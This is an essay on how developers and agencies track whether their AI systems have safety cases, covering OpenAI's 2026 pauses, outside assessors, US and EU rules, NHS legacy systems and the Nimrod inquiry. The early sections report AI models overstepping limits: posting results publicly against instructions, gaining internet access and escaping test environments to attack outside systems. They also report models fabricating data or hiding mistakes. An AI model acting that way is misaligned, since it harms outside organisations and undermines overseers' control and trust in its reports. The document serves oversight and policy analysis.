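OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. Some other runs in which models used tools received less attention. OpenAI itself had decided which contexts needed close oversight, and the two employees who questioned the oversight of testing could not change that decision.

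Ordinary use inside OpenAI had already exposed another wrong assumption. After running its usual evaluations, the company had allowed limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then behaved in ways that those evaluations had not captured. In one test, it published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. The evaluations had suited models that gave up sooner. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, replayed a small set of earlier cases with new safeguards, and then restored limited access.

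The September failure is harder to attribute to a missing review. OpenAI had rebuilt its research systems after July and tested them itself, partly by having its own models look for weaknesses. *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that on 20 September a configuration error still let a model in training gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the earlier upgrades were insufficient. A coverage figure would have counted this environment as reviewed, even though the review was wrong.

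Other developers besides OpenAI have made such mistakes. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Frenkel and colleagues report that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. In each case, the company had relied on the test being separate from the outside world. The companies didn't notice the attacks at first, so whatever checks they had made before the tests, they lacked a reliable way to detect that the separation had failed.

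Test environments probably escape review so easily because people regard them as a safety measure. A team running an evaluation to collect evidence for a safety case may not think the evaluation needs its own. But a test in which a model has tools and a goal is a deployment like any other. It should have its own inventory entry that lists the tool permissions, who confirmed that the environment was isolated, and the date. The entry matters even more if a contractor runs the test, since the developer and the contractor may each assume that the other has checked.

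There is no agreed count of these failures. Frenkel and colleagues describe about a dozen incidents at OpenAI, including some in which a model made up data or hid its mistakes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation yet, and the two counts may well be based on different definitions.

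### Stopping a whole class of workloads

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then assessed the workloads (research jobs such as evaluations, training experiments and data-processing tasks) one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. OpenAI prioritized work on safety and alignment.

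Cutting off a whole class of workloads and readmitting them only after review improves coverage more than reviewing the workloads on a list. Suppose a developer's records show 220 workloads with access to tools, but 300 are actually running. Reviewers who work from the records will miss 80 of them. If the developer cuts off the whole class, all 300 stop, and the people responsible for the unlisted 80 have to come forward if they want them back. Teams might ask for 250 of the 300 back, of which the reviewers readmit 200 and hold 50. The 50 that nobody asks for were probably abandoned. Every workload still running in that class has now passed a review, and the developer has learned how incomplete its records were.

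The method depends on defining the class correctly. "Anything that can execute code" works well because the computing system can enforce it without asking researchers to describe their workloads. A class such as "risky experiments" would let the people who overlooked the risk decide whether to stop. Workloads outside the research clusters would have kept running, so the developer has to search for them separately.

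Assessing the 250 requests would also take reviewers 5,000 hours at 20 hours each, and researchers would press them to hurry. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delay. A laboratory can accept this more easily than a hospital, where stopping every program that affects treatment could hurt more patients than the programs' faults would.

The table shows what OpenAI has said about its main pauses in 2026.

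| What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | It restored limited access some weeks before 20 July |
| Frontier model runs that could execute code or reach the internet, July | It readmitted them one workload at a time; a significant number were still on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It paused this for two weeks |
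| Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It cancelled the release but hopes to train later models from the same base |

Anthropic at first argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 31 August, it had partly changed course. It announced in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

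In November OpenAI made readmission a permanent rule for its research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an identification number and a link to an approved safety case. The software that runs the model checks whether the job has permission to continue before the model produces any output. This resembles the deployment gate in the example bank, except that the check happens throughout the job as well as at the start.

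Under this rule, OpenAI's reported coverage for these workloads should be complete almost automatically, because a job can't run without an approved safety case. True coverage depends on whether any models are running outside the system. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company continually checks for such models, which makes it one of the few developers known to test the completeness of coverage for its own AI use. The check would be even more useful if OpenAI published how many it finds.

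A researcher could also attach the wrong safety case to a job, much as the bank's developers could reuse an old inventory number. The risk is greater here because many jobs will have to share a case. When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024, it estimated that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages, and no developer will write that much for every experiment. Someone should regularly pick a few jobs at random and check that each one's tools, model and purpose match what its safety case allows.

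### What outsiders have been able to check

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of what it calls independent evaluation of its models and safeguards (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Four organisations will have access to some of its internal systems. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
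|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; the two sides haven't settled the scope of a broader study of monitoring |
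| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

These are serious organisations whose work could reveal a lot, and Transluce will see safety case documents. But as thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so no outsider will be looking for workloads that lack a safety case they should have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired regard the November terms as a retreat from that pledge. They may have their own grievances, but the terms support their view, since the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and can speak only to some staff.

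Of the claims Apollo Research has to assess, it will have particular trouble with the claim that models have not attempted to subvert their developer during internal use. A single counterexample would disprove this, but to support it, Apollo needs to know that the records it receives cover all internal use. If a model ran on an unlisted system, its records could be stored elsewhere.

Outsiders can at least check whether a developer published a safety report when it released a model. In 2025, several developers didn't. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a model card, its usual summary of a model's abilities and tests. xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report and published one the following month. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. That may have been correct, but it is also an example of scoping out, because OpenAI itself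 decided that its usual practice didn't apply.

The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, an academic survey, covers 30 prominent agents rather than the models inside them. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four, or 13%, had a published safety document specific to the agent. This matters because a report on the underlying model may not cover what happens when the agent can use a customer's email account or browser.

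These figures measure what companies disclose, so the 87% of agents without a published safety assessment may include some whose developers tested them thoroughly but kept the results private. The sample consists of prominent products, whose developers probably have more staff and more reason to publish than the makers of obscure ones, so the disclosure rate across all agents on the market could well be lower.

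### What the law requires on internal use and outside checks

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, partly covers models before release. A large developer's published framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

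A developer under SB 53 also has to follow the framework it publishes. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore possibly the law, when it released a new coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company disputed the accusation and that a violation could expose it to millions of dollars in fines. Unfortunately, this kind of enforcement means that a developer that promises to review every test environment takes on a legal risk it could avoid by promising less.

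In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to adopt a safety policy since August 2025, as Fortune notes. Many do so by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to assess risks throughout a model's life and send a report to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. These duties apply to models placed on the European market, so it is less clear what is required for models that a developer uses only internally.

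New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and a state office to oversee developers. Illinois will go further on outside checks by requiring annual independent audits.

How much those audits improve coverage will depend on where the auditors start. Auditors who only compare a developer's conduct with its published framework may never ask about a test environment that the framework leaves out. Auditors could instead start with the records of what ran on the developer's computers, randomly pick 100 jobs in which a model used tools, and ask for the safety case for each. If all 100 had a valid case, the auditors could be 95% confident that at most about 3% of such jobs in those records lacked one.

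## Dealing with systems found operating without review

An auditor who asks for the safety cases behind 100 running jobs may find that three jobs have none. People may already depend on those three, so the organisation has to decide quickly whether they can keep running. It has five options and might sensibly divide responsibility as follows.

| Choice | When it is justified | Who should sign | What to record |
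|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | It could soon do serious harm, and people can manage without it | The manager in charge of the work, at once | When it stopped, who checked that it was off, and what replaced it |
| Restrict it | The danger comes from a feature or group of users that the organisation can remove | The owner and the risk team | The limits and how the organisation enforces them |
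| Let it run for a fixed time during assessment | The likely harm is small, or stopping would do more harm | A senior manager outside the team that uses it | The reason, the remaining risk and an end date |
| Waive a requirement | Meeting the requirement would itself do harm or halt essential work | The most senior official responsible for AI risk | The requirement, the evidence and a renewal date |
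| Decide it is out of scope | It does not meet the rule's definition | Someone other than the owner | A reason that a reviewer can check, with any earlier assessment attached |

Stopping a system can be dangerous too. If a hospital switches off a program that warns of harmful drug combinations, pharmacists have to be ready to check prescriptions by hand immediately.

Restriction is often quicker and less disruptive. If the example bank finds a complaints assistant that sends replies and pays refunds, it can remove both permissions within minutes and let staff keep using the drafts. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, suggests that before running equipment under such limits, managers ask how users will learn of them, who will enforce them, and whether they could create new hazards or interact badly with one another. Removing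 the assistant's access to the payment system is much easier to enforce than an email asking staff not to use it for refunds.

A fixed period needs a default: if nobody signs again by the end date, the system should stop.

American agencies have less freedom with high-impact AI, which is broadly AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision. The White House memorandum M-25-21, available in AGORA, requires an agency to "safely discontinue" any use that doesn't meet the minimum practices unless it obtains a waiver, and offers no general grace period. Small, short pilots are exempt only if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt out. An agency could abuse this exemption by renaming an established system a pilot, so an auditor should check when staff first used the system.

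The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

Declaring a use out of scope takes much less work than a waiver. It requires at most a written notice and a public summary, and nobody has to renew the decision. An agency short of time therefore has a reason to reclassify a system even when a waiver would be more honest.

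### The deadline of 3 April 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses or discontinue those uses. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their inventories.

| Agency | What it did | What remained unclear or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
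| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Its earlier inventory gave no risk levels, so outsiders can't tell how many high-impact uses it stopped |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | Whether the answers describe adequate work |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short and said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
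| State | Retired one high-impact pilot and kept two other high-impact uses | Neither entry described an appeal process |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | The reason; it did not answer FedScoop |
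| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update | Whether their high-impact uses complied |

The uses at NASA and the EPA should have stopped on 3 April unless a waiver covered the gaps. The State Department's situation is less clear, because M-25-21 requires a chance to appeal only "when appropriate".

Energy's reclassification may well be correct, since Copilot is a general office assistant and most of what it writes isn't used to make decisions. But a scientist could also use it to judge whether a piece of equipment is safe, and one label for the whole product can't correctly describe both uses.

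Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department had waived the independent review but also classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant the tool needed no waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects more waivers as agencies refine their approach. That would not necessarily be bad, because a waiver at least leaves a named official responsible for a known gap.

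Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known the date for a year. Anex-Ries added that the agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration.

### Coverage can rise while the risk stays the same

Suppose an agency has ten deployed high-impact uses and has properly reviewed four, so its reported coverage is 40%. The table shows what happens if it gives the other six all the same treatment.

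| What the agency does with the six | Reported coverage | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews them and fixes the faults | 10 of 10, or 100% | Falls if the reviews find real faults |
| Fills in the form without doing the work | 10 of 10, or 100% | None |
| Stops them | 4 of 4, or 100% | Ends the risk from the AI, but the replacement may have risks of its own |
| Reclassifies them as not high-impact | 4 of 4, or 100% | None |
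| Waives the requirements | 4 of 10, or 100% if the agency counts waivers as compliance | None, unless the waiver avoids a harmful requirement |
| Restricts them while they wait | 4 of 10, or 40% | Falls at once |
| Posts no update | 4 of 10, or 40% | None |

Four of these responses reliably bring coverage to 100%, but two of the four leave six unreviewed systems running as before. Restricting a system reduces risk, but an agency judged only on coverage gets no credit for it and so has little reason to do it.

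Veterans Affairs' figures are harder to interpret. If it had 94 deployed high-impact uses before the deadline and only the last four failed, moving those four to "pre-deployment" raised its coverage from 96% to 100%. The change reduced risk if staff stopped using the four tools. The label doesn't prove that they did, so someone should check that nobody can still log in. The other 90 include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Completing their inventory fields made patients safer only if the work behind the answers led to a change or confirmed that none was needed.

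An agency could make a figure such as "100%" much more informative by also publishing what happened to every system that lacked a review on the day of the deadline. The breakdown could be as short as "four already reviewed, one reviewed since, two stopped, two reclassified, one waived".

### After the deadline

Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Anex-Ries asked what had been happening since April with uses that previously lacked safeguard information. The department may have finished the work on time and published it late, or it may have run those systems for three months in breach of the memorandum. It did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

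The department also removed the high-impact label from a few uses. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no justification and erased the answers it had published about safeguards. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". The original assessment may still exist in the agency's files. But M-25-21 calls for a public reason for each such decision, so the blank entry is hard to defend unless the agency published the reason elsewhere or was legally barred from doing so.

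The department did explain why it downgraded another system, a database that immigration officers search when screening visa applications. It said the database is an advanced search function whose output is not a principal basis for any decision. The tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud, so an auditor would want to see what officers do after it reports a match. Only one use was upgraded, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration.

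The Small Business Administration had no trouble meeting the April deadline because it had identified no high-impact uses of AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general called in September for better classification of such uses.

### Does a long record without trouble make a system safe?

Old systems pose a different problem because their owners can cite years of use. In October 2024 the Digital Health Networks CSO Council, a group of clinical safety officers in England, issued a statement about NHS systems that had never received a safety case. The council argued that "the scale of clinical risk is likely lower" for systems that had worked for many years without issue.

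Oskrochi and colleagues, whose survey found no safety case of either kind for most reported NHS systems, reply that the risk is unknown. They distinguish hidden failures, which an organisation lacks the knowledge or means to notice, from latent ones, which lie dormant until particular conditions trigger them. Their examples include the national breast screening system, where a fault affecting 122,000 women went undiscovered or uncorrected from 2009 to 2018. Faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system contributed to the convictions of more than 700 subpostmasters over 20 years.

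The council has a point about faults that people can see. Suppose staff have used a system 100,000 times and would have noticed any harmful error. If they have seen none, the bank or hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3 in 100,000. More generally, with *N* uses and a share *d* of harmful errors that staff would notice and report:

Upper bound on the rate of harmful errors ≈ 3 ÷ (*N* × *d*)

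If staff would notice and report only one error in ten, the bound rises to 30 in 100,000. If they would notice none, even a long record provides no evidence about such errors. Staff soon notice when a records system crashes, but they are much less likely to notice when a calculator puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 8% instead of 12%.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its use have stayed the same. Oskrochi and colleagues think it highly unlikely that systems installed since 2012 have had no updates. If a supplier changed an AI system's model last month, only one month of use is relevant, even if staff have used the product for five years.

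However, the researchers' examples don't refute the council's claim. The researchers chose systems that had failed, so their examples can't show how common such faults are among old systems, or whether new systems have more. Horizon's harm also depended heavily on how the Post Office treated the people it accused, as the researchers acknowledge in their table. The fault in another of their four examples, a records system that sent clinical orders to the wrong place, was discovered within two years, so it provides little evidence about software that has run for fifteen.

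An organisation can reasonably give a system with a long trouble-free record lower priority for review if its dangerous failures would be obvious, but it shouldn't exempt the system. If failures could go unnoticed, a small test is better evidence than another trouble-free year. A pharmacist could recalculate 50 old doses by hand, or a lender could ask someone to decide 50 old applications without seeing the AI's advice. Some NHS organisations told the researchers that they instead review an old system after a serious incident or when it undergoes development. A review after a serious incident comes too late for at least one patient, and may never happen if the failure is hidden.

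### The Nimrod safety case

Britain's Ministry of Defence obtained a safety case for the Nimrod, an old aircraft with a long record. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented this.

New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a ministry team prepared one for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Most of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The inquiry's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what followed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the danger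 of fire from a hot-air duct near the fuel tanks, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports, and the ministry team later rated the duct hazard "Tolerable".

The military's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, lists some of the false statements in the Nimrod's safety case. The case wrongly listed a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire began. It also described the hot-air duct as used only while starting the engines, though crews routinely used it throughout a flight. Any of the crew could have corrected this. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

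The Nimrod's safety record, which had reassured everyone, was also worse than they thought. The aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to accept the leaks as normal. In 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. When people say a system has run for thirty years without trouble, it may therefore only be that nobody has read the fault reports recently.

The Nimrod's entry in a coverage table would have changed from "no safety case" to "safety case" in 2005, although the fire hazard was unchanged. The ministry would arguably have been safer leaving the entry blank, which might at least have prompted someone to look. Safety cases are still worth doing, since the inquiry concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

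A team clearing a backlog of AI systems faces the same temptation, because everyone wants each system to continue and the team has a target number of documents to finish. In his speech, Haddon-Cave endorses advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York. They warn against trying to reconstruct the case that someone should have written during development. They recommend starting with how people use the system now, looking for hazards and deciding which need action first. The case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and indicate what still needs work, rather than try to prove that the system is safe.

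The ministry's current guidance broadly follows this approach. For equipment already in service without a safety case, it recommends a safety appraisal that starts with the likely risks in use and draws on accident records, defect records and staff accounts. The guidance also says that people have most likely already identified all the hazards of such equipment. This comes uncomfortably close to "safe anyway", but the guidance recommends the appraisal whether or not that claim is true.

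Reviewers can look for a Nimrod-style case by choosing one safeguard from the document and checking that it exists. If the safety case for the bank's complaints assistant relies on an employee reading every reply, the reviewer can check how long employees spend on each one. If they send most replies three seconds after the draft appears, they aren't reading them. Someone who uses the system every day should also read the case before anyone signs it. If a team finishes 30 cases in a row without recommending any changes, its manager should have another team redo a few of them.

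### Working through a backlog

The bank that compared its inventory with its logs found 152 systems, of which 60 had a valid safety case. That leaves 92 unassessed systems. Suppose its reviewers can assess six systems a month, while staff start using four new ones a month without review. The backlog shrinks by only two a month:

Months to clear = backlog ÷ (assessments per month − new unassessed systems per month) = 92 ÷ (6 − 4) = 46

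If staff started six new systems a month and the bank assessed six a month, it would never catch up. If it assessed eight a month, it would catch up in 23 months.

The bank could instead make every new system wait for a safety case and give all six monthly assessments to the backlog. It would clear the 92 systems in about 16 months (92 ÷ 6). But four new systems would join the waiting list each month, so about 60 would be waiting by then. Reviewers would need another 30 months to catch up, so clearing the whole queue would still take about 46 months.

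The rule therefore changes which systems have to wait but adds no capacity. The next table shows the waiting in system-months (one system for one month).

| | New systems start at once | New systems wait |
|---|---|---|
| Time until no unassessed system is running | 46 months | About 16 months |
| Use without review | About 2,100 system-months | About 700 system-months |
| Delay to new systems | None | About 1,400 system-months |

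Making new systems wait cuts unreviewed use by two-thirds, but they would wait nearly eight months on average, and the first ones more than 15. If each would have saved the bank £5,000 a month, the delay would cost about £7 million. Some would also have protected customers, for instance by catching fraud that staff miss. The bank could review such a system early, as long as a senior manager accepts that an old system will wait longer. It could also spend some of the £7 million on more reviewers.

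Reviewing the backlog in order of possible harm costs much less than reviewing it in random order. Suppose 12 of the 92 systems can move money or decide who gets a loan, and each causes an expected loss of £10,000 a month until someone assesses it. The other 80 each cause an expected loss of £1,000 a month. If new systems wait until the backlog is cleared, the expected loss over that time is about £1.5 million in random order, but about £0.8 million if reviewers assess those 12 first. These figures generously assume that each assessment removes the whole loss. Either way, the backlog takes the same time to clear and the coverage figure rises at the same rate.

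The dangerous systems will probably take longer to assess. If the 12 dangerous systems take 200 hours each and the other 80 take 20 hours each, the backlog needs 4,000 hours. Reviewers who start with the 12 will use 60% of that time to clear 13% of the systems. A manager who watches only the coverage figure will think the reviewers are slow and may push them towards the easy systems.

The 12 also shouldn't run unrestricted while they wait. The bank could spend half an hour on each of the 92 systems in the first week, or 46 hours, to decide which to stop, which to restrict and which can safely continue for now. It should also expect the backlog to grow, because it estimated that about 47 more systems were still unfound. If it finds them all and none has a safety case, the backlog becomes 139. Clearing that would take about 23 months if new systems wait, or almost six years if they don't.

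A system that will soon be shut down may not need a full safety case. Under Ministry of Defence guidance, remaining service life is an important factor in how much work to do. But managers need to be sure of the date. The ministry repeatedly extended the Nimrod's retirement date, and XV230 would probably have stopped flying before September 2006 if its replacement had arrived on time. If the bank skips an assessment because a system will close in March, it should set the system's access keys to expire on 31 March and require a safety case from anyone who wants them back.
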